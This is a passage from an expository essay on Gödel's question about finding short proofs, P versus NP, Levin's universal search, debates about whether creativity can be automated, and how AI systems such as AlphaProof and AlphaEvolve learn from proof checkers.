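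Gödel also wondered how quickly one can test whether a number is prime. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena later found a polynomial-time algorithm, so his analogy was a good one within number theory. But the fast algorithms for these problems rely on special properties of primes, and nobody knows of comparable properties that all formal proofs share.

Gödel's other reason was that he saw no way to prove more than a weak lower bound, φ(n) ≥ kn. His letter doesn't prove that bound, but Buss (1995) does in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. Suppose a machine M could always give the right answer within δn steps, where δ is a small constant. Gödel's technique of self-reference gives a formula F that amounts to "M does not accept F within δn steps". If M accepts F in that time, F is false, so M has accepted a formula that has no proof. If M does not accept F in that time, F is true and can be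 proved by writing out what M does. Buss found a way to fit this record into n symbols, so M has missed a short proof and is wrong in this case too.

This leaves an enormous gap between kn and 50ⁿ, and as far as anyone knows, Gödel's kn² is still possible. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests people who want to prove P ≠ NP should first try to show that SAT has no quadratic algorithm. Fortnow predicts they will fail at that too, though it ought to be much easier.

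Buss (2021) argues against Gödel's optimism in the slides for a talk, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. His first premise is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together. His second is that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, where n is not excessively large. He concludes that no feasible method can reliably decide this. The argument is valid, but someone who takes Gödel's possibility seriously has no reason to accept the first premise, since if a fast method exists, mathematics has been difficult only because nobody has found it.

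### The exact problem, and why it is in NP

To compare Gödel's question with P versus NP, we need to state it as a decision problem. Fix a formal system T, such as set theory. Bounded proof search is then the following problem:

- **Input:** a statement S and a string of n ones.
- **Question:** does S have a proof in T of at most n symbols?

Writing a number n as n ones is called unary notation. The notation matters here because polynomial time depends on the length of the input. In decimal, the number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, while a proof of that length takes a million symbols. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the number of digits would not have time to read such a proof, so the problem would be hard just because proofs are long, however easy they were to discover. With n in unary, the algorithm may take a number of steps polynomial in the length of the proof it is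 looking for.

Bounded proof search is in NP because the proof itself can serve as the certificate. A proof of at most n symbols has at most n lines, so the checker for Hilbert's format needs fewer than n³ comparisons of at most a few times n steps each, or at most a constant times n⁴ steps in total. Checkers are much faster in practice because the proof lists the earlier results each step uses. The full export of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 61,570,595,788 bytes, and Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

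### Turning a SAT formula into a theorem

To show that bounded proof search is NP-hard, it is enough to translate SAT into it, since every problem in NP translates into SAT. The idea is to turn a formula into the statement that the formula is satisfiable. For the three-variable formula used earlier to explain SAT, the statement is:

There are truth values x, y and z such that (x or y or z) and (not-x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or not-z).

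Anyone who knows a satisfying assignment can easily prove this. With x = true, y = false and z = true, the proof first evaluates the three brackets:

1. (true or false or true) is true.
2. (not-true or false or true) is true.
3. (not-true or not-false or not-true) is true.
4. So all three brackets are true for these values.
5. So there are truth values x, y and z that make the whole formula true.

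A complete formal proof breaks these into smaller steps, but it is still short. If the formula has s symbols, the proof needs at most a constant times s lines, each at most a constant times s symbols long. The total is at most cs² symbols, where the constant c depends only on the formal system. The translation therefore outputs the statement together with n = cs² ones, which takes polynomial time.

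If the formula is satisfiable, the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If it isn't, the statement is false, and T can refute it by checking every assignment. If T is consistent, it cannot also prove the statement. The statement then has a short proof exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast program for bounded proof search would also give a fast program for SAT, and hence for every problem in NP.

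The translation only produces a statement and a length limit, leaving the search for a satisfying assignment to the program that looks for the proof. The argument works for any consistent system T that has rules for reasoning about "true" and "false" and can express "there is", even if T contains no deep mathematics. Buss proved that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which cannot express "there is" and so requires a different translation.

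The argument establishes that no efficient program can solve bounded proof search for all statements unless P = NP. Mathematicians do not typically work on the statements used in the argument, and whether the conclusion matters for the statements they do work on is a separate question.

### From a yes-or-no answer to the proof itself

A program that solved bounded proof search would output only "yes" or "no". Mathematicians who learned from it that a conjecture has a proof of a million symbols would still want to see the proof. In the example of the squares, reciprocity showed that a suitable number exists without producing the number 10. For proofs, though, one can always use a program that answers the yes-or-no question quickly to find a proof.

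The method relies on a slightly different question, which is whether S has a proof of at most n symbols that begins with the string w. This problem is also in NP, because a proof is a certificate. It therefore translates into bounded proof search, so a fast program for bounded proof search gives a fast program for this problem.

Suppose S has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols in an alphabet of 50. We run the program with each of the 50 symbols as w until it outputs "yes". That symbol begins some proof, so we keep it and find the second symbol the same way, then the third, and so on. Before adding each new symbol, we check with the proof checker whether the string is already a complete proof. For the toy system's proof that 12 is even, we might get "yes" for "1", "no" for "10" and "11", and "yes" for "12", and we would eventually spell out all five lines.

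This takes at most 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 runs of the program, whereas there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings of 1,000 symbols. So few runs are needed because a single run can rule out every string with a given beginning. A person who writes the first line of a proof usually cannot tell whether it can be completed, but could find out after every symbol by running this program.

If we don't know how long the proof is, we can try n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the program outputs "yes". We can also run the same search on "not S" at the same time, in case the conjecture is false. Anyone can check the resulting proof, so nobody needs to trust the program that found it.

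### Levin's universal search

If P = NP, an efficient program for finding short proofs exists, and Levin realized that we would already know one. His 1973 paper contains a theorem that every search problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and an additional polynomial amount of time. *levins great discoveries* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, notes that Levin did not indicate how to prove this.

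The algorithm runs every possible program at once and runs the proof checker on whatever they output, stopping as soon as it has a valid proof of S. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how to divide up the time, with a program L bits long getting a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the total. One way to do this is to work in phases, where phase i runs each program of fewer than i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Nearly all the programs output nonsense or nothing, but this only wastes time.

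Suppose that some program of 1,000 bits finds a proof of any statement S in n³ steps, where n is the length of the shortest proof of S. Levin's algorithm also runs this program, but spends only 1 step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on it. It therefore finds a proof after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n³ steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, but it doesn't depend on S or n, so the running time is still polynomial. If P = NP, Levin's algorithm is an efficient proof finder by the official definition, even if the proof that P = NP doesn't describe a fast algorithm.

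Universal search is useless in practice. Each additional bit in a program's length doubles the slowdown, and a program of just 125 typed characters is already 1,000 bits long. Universal search would eventually run large AI models too, but they take up trillions of bits, so they would get less than one step in every 2 to the power of a trillion.

Universal search has a slowdown exponential in the length of the competing program, and Trevisan (2010) explains in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that we cannot expect to fix this. If the slowdown were polynomial, P would equal NP. For every theorem with a proof of n symbols, there is a program only slightly longer than the proof that contains it and prints it in about n steps. A universal search with a polynomial slowdown would take at most polynomially longer than this program, so it would find every short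 proof in polynomial time.

Levin's algorithm has two further limitations. It never outputs "no", so if S has no proof, it runs forever unless someone sets a time limit. It also relies completely on the proof checker. If the checker has a bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the search may well find a short program that exploits the bug before it finds a genuine proof. Checkers have become more trustworthy. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions two that have been formally proved, on the basis of set theory, never to accept an invalid proof.

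Universal search matters for the debate about creativity because it uses no mathematical insight. If P = NP, this procedure, which fits on a page, is as fast as the best possible mathematician on long enough problems, up to a constant factor. But the constant is so large that we can infer little from this about problems of the size anyone will ever work on.

### Exponents and constants

Even a specific polynomial-time algorithm with a small constant might not help mathematicians, because its exponent could be too large. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps would need 10⁶⁰ steps for a proof of a million symbols. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 10⁴² seconds, more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe. Gödel avoided this problem by asking about running times of kn and kn². His question is more demanding than P versus NP, because P = NP would allow any fixed exponent.

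Even the difference between n² and n³ is important for very long proofs. At an assumed 40 characters per line, the 17.4 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis come to about 7 × 10⁸ symbols. But the Lean source contains commands that generate many small steps, so the exported file that Sutherland checked is a better guide to the length of a complete formal proof. The following table gives the time that a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need to find a proof of each length, with k = 1:

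| Version of the proof | Length n | Time for n² steps | Time for n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean source, at 40 characters per line | 7 × 10⁸ | about half a second | about 11 years |
| Exported proof | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | about an hour | about 7 million years |

With k = 1,000, these times would be a thousand times longer. A shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis may exist, in which case the algorithm would need less time.

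P ≠ NP could also be true and make little practical difference. Stockmeyer and Meyer point out in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* that a lower bound of cⁿ steps may become prohibitive only for very long inputs if c is barely greater than 1. Aaronson's example of 1.00000001ⁿ is only about 1,100 when n = 7 × 10⁸. P ≠ NP alone would not show that a particular search is infeasible, because it would not tell us how many steps the search requires.

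Gödel ended his discussion by asking how much one can generally improve on trial and error. The October 2026 algorithm for SAT is a partial answer, but it does not carry over easily to proofs. In an alphabet of 50 symbols, each symbol takes six bits, so a proof of 1,000 symbols takes 6,000. To express "these bits are a valid proof of S" as a SAT formula, we also need variables for the steps of the checker, and these can outnumber the bits of the proof. An algorithm that solves SAT faster than trial and error may then still be slower than trying all the proofs directly. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm yields nothing new for problems such as the traveling salesman because the number of variables grows in this way.

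An algorithm can slightly beat exhaustive search when certificates are very quick to check. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that if a Turing machine can check a certificate in T steps, an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem in 2^E steps, where E is a constant multiple of T(log log T)³/√(log T). For large T, E is smaller than T. But if checking a proof of n symbols takes n log n steps, E exceeds n, and the method is no better than trying every string.

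### Theorems that have no short proof

Even a perfect search algorithm must write a proof one symbol at a time, so it is no use for theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous. Some of these theorems look trivial, such as the pigeonhole principle: if n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two share a hole. For any n, we can write the principle's negation as a SAT formula with a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole. The formula requires every pigeon to have a hole and no two pigeons to share one, so it is unsatisfiable.

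Resolution is a simple proof system for showing that formulas are unsatisfiable. Its only rule lets us infer "A or B" from "x or A" and "not-x or B". A proof is complete when it reaches an empty bracket, which no assignment can make true. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. An algorithm that outputs resolution proofs therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, whether or not P = NP. This limit affects the leading SAT solvers, which rely on a method whose refutations amount to resolution proofs.

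People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can count, but resolution has no convenient way to express counting. In 1987 Buss showed that ordinary propositional logic, which allows more complicated formulas in the intermediate steps, has proofs of it of polynomial length. So Haken's theorem reveals a weakness of resolution rather than a difficulty in the principle itself. Similar weaknesses are much harder to prove for stronger systems. *Some remarks on the lengths of propositional proofs* (Buss 1995) describes the best lower bounds on proof length then known for ordinary propositional logic as quite easy to obtain.

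If P = NP, there is even a propositional proof system in which every valid formula has a short proof. A fast algorithm could determine whether a formula is valid, and a record of its computation would serve as the proof. For systems that can express ordinary arithmetic, P = NP offers no such escape. Let T be a consistent system of this kind, and let R be the statement

"R has no proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

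If R had such a proof, R would be false. That proof could be checked within T, so T would prove both R and its negation. Since T is consistent, R has no such proof, which means that R is true. Unlike the statement in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, R is also provable in T, because a proof in T can check every shorter string and show that none of them proves R. But this proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

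A less artificial example is the statement that T proves no contradiction in N symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 showed that any proof of this statement in T needs at least N to the power of ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number. The statement itself can be very short, because a few symbols are enough to define a gigantic N.

A different choice of axioms can make such proofs much shorter. The argument that R is true took only a few sentences, but it assumed that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. If we add this assumption to T as an axiom, R has a short proof. Gödel stated a much more general result in 1936, without proof. It compares a system of arithmetic with the next stronger one, which also covers sets of the first system's objects. Some theorems of the weaker system have far shorter proofs in the stronger one, and no computable function limits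 how much longer their proofs in the weaker system may be. The exception Gödel made in his letter for the choice of axioms is therefore a large one, because even with a perfect machine for finding short proofs, someone would have to choose axioms from which short proofs exist.

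## Creativity as finding what is easy to check

A program that quickly found every reasonably short proof would do much of the work people admire mathematicians for. Avi Wigderson, a complexity theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, generalized this idea in a 2006 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *P, NP and Mathematics* (Wigderson, 2007). He thought "can creativity be automated?" was a fair translation of P versus NP into ordinary language, as long as creativity means "the abundant, verifiable kind". The mathematician Doron Zeilberger quoted the passage in *Opinion 76* (2006) to attack it.

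Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, explains the idea to non-specialists. He argues that people who seriously set out to find something expect to recognize it quickly once they have it. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for more than three centuries, but once Andrew Wiles had written one, in about 200 pages, others needed only a couple of years to verify it. Wigderson guesses that a completely formal version might have filled 20,000 pages, and that a program could have checked them in one second. That speed is realistic, since the checker that accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis processed more than 300 million bytes a second, or about 100,000 pages of 3,000 characters.

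Wigderson finds the same pattern outside mathematics. The Large Hadron Collider produces billions of particle collisions a second, of which fewer than one in a million contain anything new, so physicists had to write programs that decide immediately which data to keep. He calls these programs an efficient recognition device for new knowledge. He also speculates, "pushing our luck a bit", that the pleasure of hearing a piano sonata comes from some efficient process by which the listener evaluates it.

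If P = NP, efficient programs could find whatever efficient programs can recognize. Wigderson illustrates this with packing suitcases into the trunk of a car, an NP-complete problem. One could translate the question of whether a theorem has a proof of at most n symbols into a list of suitcases, pack them with a fast algorithm, and translate the packing back into a proof. So the creativity needed for packing would be enough to solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

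If the suitcases don't fit, this shows only that the claim has no proof of n symbols or fewer. Wigderson omits the length limit when he writes that a mathematical claim is false if no packing exists. Yates also omits it in *On the Mathematical Problem of Human Creativity*, when he writes that P = NP would let computers find a formal proof of any provable theorem.

In *Reasons to believe* (September 2006), Aaronson gave ten arguments for P ≠ NP. The ninth is that if P = NP, there would be no fundamental gap between solving a problem and recognizing the solution. He wrote that "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". In the same way, anyone able to check a proof line by line would be a Gauss, and anyone able to spot a good way to invest would be a Warren Buffett. He also asked why, if we lived in such a universe, we wouldn't have evolved to take advantage of it.

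One reader asked whether finding a group of mutual friends in a network was as rich as creativity in general. Aaronson answered that it is as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, which includes proofs and concise theories that explain observations. He admitted that Mozart was a less convincing example than Gauss and Buffett. Buffett seems doubtful too, because nobody can check today whether an investment strategy will make money, so Gauss is the best example of the three.

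### From recognition to automation

Written out in steps, the argument for Wigderson's translation is roughly this:

1. Creative work consists of finding things that people can recognize as good when they see them.
2. Recognizing such a thing amounts to a polynomial-time check.
3. So creative work consists of solving problems in NP.
4. Efficient programs can solve every problem in NP if and only if P = NP.
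5. So efficient programs can do creative work if and only if P = NP.

For formal proofs, the second line is true, because proof checkers run in polynomial time. Mathematicians accept each other's papers in a less orderly way. De Wolf (2022) notes in *Avi Wigderson's work and influence* that the reader of a proof often questions the author until satisfied. In *Turing Award Winner*, a 2026 interview with The Peterman Post, Wigderson mentions a 200-page paper that settled well-known conjectures in mathematics and physics, and that a journal's referees had been reading for almost six years. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, follows several proofs that turned out to be flawed but that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was sound. A proof checker would have rejected the flawed versions.

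Referees are slow partly because each step an author leaves out requires a small proof search. Formalization fills these gaps and turns recognizing a correct proof into a polynomial-time check. People may also call a proof good because it is elegant or explains why the theorem is true, but nobody has written a checker for these qualities.

The step to the last line has a bigger gap. The third line places creative work inside NP, which is enough to show one direction, that efficient programs can do all of it if P = NP. But if creative work were only an easy part of NP, efficient programs could do it even if P ≠ NP. Ruling this out requires assuming that creative work includes every possible input of some NP-complete problem, even the pointless ones.

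Wigderson makes this assumption openly, saying that his concern is "complete, universal creativity, rather than sporadic instances of it". With that definition the last line follows, but no human has ever been creative in this sense. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody supposes that he could have proved every statement that has a 200-page proof. P ≠ NP would rule out automating universal creativity, but it would not rule out a program that does what Wiles and Gauss did.

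Wigderson also admits he has "sneakily moved" from tasks to problems. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is a single task, whereas a problem in NP has infinitely many inputs. He answers that one can usually collect similar tasks into a problem. That's true, but the resulting problem may be hard because of tasks nobody had in mind.

Popular versions of the translation tend to drop the word "efficiently", which Wigderson included in the heading of his 2009 discussion. Without that word, the answer would be yes whether or not P = NP, because a program can always try every string of n symbols.

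### Zeilberger's attack and Aaronson's reply

In the lecture, Wigderson gave a psychological reason why people doubt that P = NP. He said they admire Wiles's proof because it seems to require a leap that most people couldn't make, let alone "a simple mechanical device". Zeilberger, of Rutgers University, has long argued that computers will do mathematics better than people. In December 2006, he called the passage "human chauvinistic bravado, reminiscent of Penrose-style crackpotness", referring to Penrose's argument that mathematicians do something no computer can.

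Zeilberger wrote that computers are not that simple and that people are not as complex as Wigderson thinks. In his view, creativity is nothing but the use of heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to) that "Mother Nature" has programmed into us. Once computers learn to "cheat" in the same way, he argued, people will lose their tiny remaining advantage. He predicted that automated creativity would very soon surpass human creativity, but he still held that "P is not NP".

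Aaronson, a former postdoctoral researcher under Wigderson, replied in January 2008 with *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76*. Aaronson (2008) says that the case for P ≠ NP doesn't need a Penrose-style leap of faith about human creativity. In our experience, searching for a solution to a combinatorial problem is hit-or-miss, and when we succeed, it is because we know something special about the problem's structure, no doubt with help from a billion years of evolution. One can therefore speculate that brute-force search is in general unavoidable for any intelligent entity, human or artificial. He adds that this is close to Zeilberger's own reasons for believing P ≠ NP.

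Zeilberger has a point about the wording, since the passage he quotes does appeal to a feeling that machines can't make leaps. But Aaronson's version reaches the same conclusion without that feeling. Wigderson doesn't follow Penrose either, and writes in the 2009 essay that all the evidence shows that the brain is an efficient computational device. Aaronson's version now has a different weakness, because the SAT algorithm of October 2026 is enormously faster than brute force on large formulas. The algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so one can keep the conclusion by replacing "brute-force search" with "a very long search".

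The complexity theorist Luca Trevisan took a middle position within days of Zeilberger's attack, in *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), a post on his blog In Theory. He shared Zeilberger's belief that algorithms can emulate human mathematical creativity and will eventually surpass it. But he thought Zeilberger had misunderstood the argument, which is that creating something good seems to take much more effort than appreciating it, for people and algorithms alike. This is the most defensible reading of Wigderson's translation, because it compares two activities and leaves open who or what performs them.

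Zeilberger also thought it peripheral that solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, since this doesn't explain why they are hard to find. Aaronson agrees that it doesn't, but says easy checking helps explain why P versus NP is so hard to resolve. If the solutions took exponential time to check, it would be trivial to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds them.

Zeilberger also didn't accept that thousands of NP-complete problems are thousands of separate reasons to believe P ≠ NP. They can be translated into one another, so he counts them as essentially one problem. Aaronson's reply doesn't address this. In the 2026 interview, Wigderson stresses that people have spent many decades looking for fast algorithms for versions of the problem that look very different, often to make their companies richer. Their failures are evidence even if there is only one problem, but weaker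 evidence than thousands of independent failures would be.

Zeilberger also distrusted asking how running times grow as inputs get longer, because the world is finite. Aaronson defends this approach as a useful idealization. The disagreement matters most for famous conjectures. Zeilberger points out that the Riemann hypothesis is one statement whose proof has one fixed length, so no input grows. Aaronson responds that one can ask whether the hypothesis has a proof of at most n symbols, as Gödel did in his letter, and how the time needed to answer depends on n.

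This reply overlooks that a simple program can answer Aaronson's question. Suppose the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis has N symbols. A program that outputs "yes" if n is at least N, and "no" otherwise, answers the question almost instantly for every n. The program exists even if we don't know N. Gödel's own question avoids this problem because it is about all statements at once, but for that reason Zeilberger is right that we couldn't learn from the answer how hard any particular conjecture is.

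Finally, Zeilberger advised complexity theorists to use computers. He believed that a proof of P ≠ NP exists but is so long that people will never find it by themselves. Aaronson had tried using a computer to search for the smallest algebraic circuit that computes the permanent, a certain function of a 4-by-4 grid of numbers, but there were too many possibilities. Aaronson asked for a concrete suggestion that didn't involve waiting for "general-purpose AI-bots".

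### Two independent questions

Zeilberger, Trevisan and Wigderson all think that the mind is mechanical and that P ≠ NP. Other combinations are possible too:

| | The mind is mechanical | The mind is not mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| **P = NP** | Some program can do whatever mathematicians do. Another program efficiently finds every short proof, but mathematicians' brains don't run it. | No program can do everything mathematicians do, but an efficient program finds every short proof. |
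| **P ≠ NP** | Some program can do whatever mathematicians do. Every efficient program misses some short proofs, and so do mathematicians. | No program can do everything mathematicians do, and no efficient program finds every short proof. Mathematicians may miss some as well. |

P either equals NP or it doesn't, so mathematics allows only one of the two rows. Within either row, though, both columns remain possible.

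Suppose first that P = NP. A mechanical mind could still be bad at finding proofs, because a brain may run a slow algorithm when a fast one exists. For centuries, people tested large numbers for primality by slow methods, although a polynomial-time method existed that no one had yet discovered. The mind could also be non-mechanical, since we can't infer how people find proofs from a program that finds them. Penrose could accept P = NP without changing his argument, because it relies on Gödel's theorem.

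If P ≠ NP, every efficient program fails on some inputs. This is compatible with the view that mathematicians are efficient programs, because mathematicians often fail. It is also compatible with the view that they are not, because P ≠ NP is about Turing machines and not about minds of another kind.

P ≠ NP therefore does not imply that people have an advantage over machines. They would have one only if they could find short proofs that efficient programs miss, and P ≠ NP gives no reason to believe they can. If the mind is mechanical and works at a reasonable speed, the limit applies to people directly. If the brain exploits quantum effects, Wigderson remarks, one can replace P with the class of problems that quantum computers solve efficiently, and the principles stay the same.

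Human success at finding proofs also does not show that P = NP, even if the brain is an efficient computer. Wigderson comes close to suggesting otherwise when he writes that any problem solved by any brain was "(by definition) an efficiently solvable problem". This is true if "problem" means a single task, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but it implies nothing about P and NP. No brain has ever solved an NP-complete problem for all its inputs. People deal with only finitely many inputs in a lifetime, and any record of success on those is compatible with P ≠ NP.

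### A useless algorithm and an unbeatable machine

Even if P = NP, the best algorithm for SAT might take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹ steps for an input of just two symbols. *why we lose sleep some nights* (2012), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, calls such an algorithm "galactic", meaning that nobody can run it. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) calls this running time, or one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n, extremely unlikely. It predicts that if someone did discover such an algorithm, people would think it worth spending perhaps more than the cost of the Large Hadron Collider to find out whether they could improve it.

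Until they succeeded, mathematicians would work as they do now, and people who appreciate symphonies would still be unable to write them. A reader pointed out to Aaronson that his ten arguments might equally support the view that P = NP with a large exponent. He conceded this for four of them, including the one about Mozart. The Mozart argument is therefore evidence against a usable algorithm, and it counts against P = NP only if we also assume that a polynomial-time algorithm would be usable. The evolutionary form of the argument depends on the same assumption, because natural selection can't use a program that needs 10³⁰¹ steps.

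Creativity in this world is, however, automated under Wigderson's translation, even though no machine has found a proof. He partly allows for such cases by noting that standards stricter than polynomial time may be more relevant in practice.

In the second world, P ≠ NP, but machines prove everything that mathematicians can prove, and much more besides. Trevisan gives an example that shows how little P ≠ NP might interfere with this. It would be a historic milestone, he writes, to prove that SAT requires at least

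2⁻³⁰⁰ × n^((log n)/100) steps.

This grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it would establish P ≠ NP. But if the logarithm is base 2, the bound stays below a single step until n exceeds about 10⁵², which is more symbols than the Earth has atoms. The theorem would therefore not rule out a program that instantly solves every formula anyone will ever write down. Trevisan says the real goal is a statement about inputs of realistic size, for instance that no circuit with fewer than 2³⁰⁰ components solves SAT for all formulas of up to 10,000 brackets. Even this would not rule out machines that solve nearly all of those formulas.

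The second world may be close to our own. Fortnow uses "Optiland" to mean a situation where we get most of the benefits of P = NP while our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable, and he writes in Computational Complexity that AI and other advances in computing have brought us there. Zeilberger also predicted this world in 2006, with automated creativity surpassing ours and P still not equal to NP.

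By Wigderson's translation, creativity in this second world is not automated, even though nobody would need a mathematician to find a proof. The verification-discovery gap would still exist, but between what the machines can check and what they can find. Any efficient program would miss short proofs of infinitely many statements. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing proofs in a table, and the repaired program would show that P = NP. The machines could easily check any of the missed proofs if given them. Trevisan similarly wrote of levels of "genius" that we would recognize if we saw them but are prepared to consider infeasible.

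## What AI systems have proved and how they search

The AI systems that proved the theorems of 2025 and 2026 get much of their ability from the verification-discovery gap. Developers can let a program make millions of attempts, keep the few that pass a quick check, and train the program on those.

### How a model learns from a checker

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, developers run it on an enormous amount of human writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describing a model that wrote Olympiad proofs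 in 2025 as "a next-word prediction machine".

With no other training, a model imitates what people write, so it produces text that looks like a proof whether or not it is one. Reinforcement learning corrects this by rewarding success. For proofs, it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes an attempt, which may be a single step, a whole proof or a computer program.
2. A checker accepts or rejects the attempt. The checker may be Lean, a formula that computes a score, or another language model.
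3. Developers adjust the model's numbers so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely.
4. The improved model tries again, including on problems where all its earlier attempts failed.

OpenAI built an early prover of this kind for Lean. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that the prover solved a variety of high school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each new proof became training data for the next round.

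Fast checking also helps after training. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a theorem has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the attempts are short, Lean can pick out the correct ones in minutes, while a referee who needed a day for each would take most of a year. Without any checker, a mathematician would have 300 plausible proofs, about three of them correct, and would not know which ones.

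If only one attempt in a trillion succeeds, though, the model will almost never produce a proof to learn from. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve occasionally, and they hope that learning from these will help it solve harder ones.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof checks its proofs with Lean. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, credits it with pioneering the technique of writing proofs directly in Lean or a similar language instead of translating them from English.

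AlphaProof builds a proof step by step. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, for example, the model might propose treating even and odd n separately. Lean carries out this step and returns two smaller goals. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which is even. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1), which is also even. If the model proposes a step that doesn't apply, Lean immediately returns an error. The model also estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion, and AlphaProof spends more time on the ones with the shortest estimated distance.

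People have written too few Lean proofs to train such a system, but AlphaProof mainly needs statements, because it can look for the proofs itself. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, each in many ways, which gave about 80 million statements. A mistranslation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving the resulting statement.

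When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates many variations on it, trains on those it can solve, then returns to the original. It used this method to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took days to solve some of them, whereas the students had nine hours for all six.

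### AlphaEvolve

For some problems, a numerical score is enough to check a proposed solution. Suppose we want to place as many points as possible on a grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. An arrangement of 100 points contains 161,700 triples, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The score is the number of points, or zero if any triple forms an isosceles triangle.

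AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for objects like this indirectly. The company's language model Gemini writes Python programs that construct them, and another program scores the results. AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well and puts them in later prompts for Gemini to modify, so the scores guide AlphaEvolve's search without training Gemini.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports a test that four mathematicians, including Terence Tao of UCLA, ran in the first half of 2025. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, usually spending a day or two on each. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, said an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the team was not expert in many of the fields. The mathematicians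 chose the problems and wrote the prompts. They found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though they don't know why.

A better score shows that the new object beats the old record, but it doesn't prove that no better object exists or explain why the object is good. In October 2025, mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity connected with ways of shuffling a deck of cards. It produced about 50 lines of code, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the mathematicians worked out what the short program did, they recognized high-dimensional cubes in a structure that experts had studied for 50 years without seeing them. The score had nothing to do with cubes, so this discovery depended on people reading the code.

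### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean. It was a reasoning model, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying that an earlier model "thought for seconds", while the new one "thinks for hours".

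The model worked under the students' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or mathematical software. According to Scientific American, three former Olympiad medalists graded its proofs and gave full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. Its score of 35 out of 42 was the minimum for gold, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. A Google DeepMind system got the same score.

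The model was general-purpose, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train a model that took second place in a programming contest. OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem or the model's training data. Developers often train reasoning models by giving them problems with known numerical answers and rewarding any working that ends in the right one. This check is easy to run but weaker than Lean's, because faulty working sometimes ends in the right answer.

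Written proofs need a different checker, which can be another language model. Castelvecchi describes Aletheia, a Google system that includes a "verifier" for mathematical text. Liam Price, an English amateur with no university degree, does something similar by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he gives a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the same chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks right. Such checkers still miss many errors and report some that aren't there.

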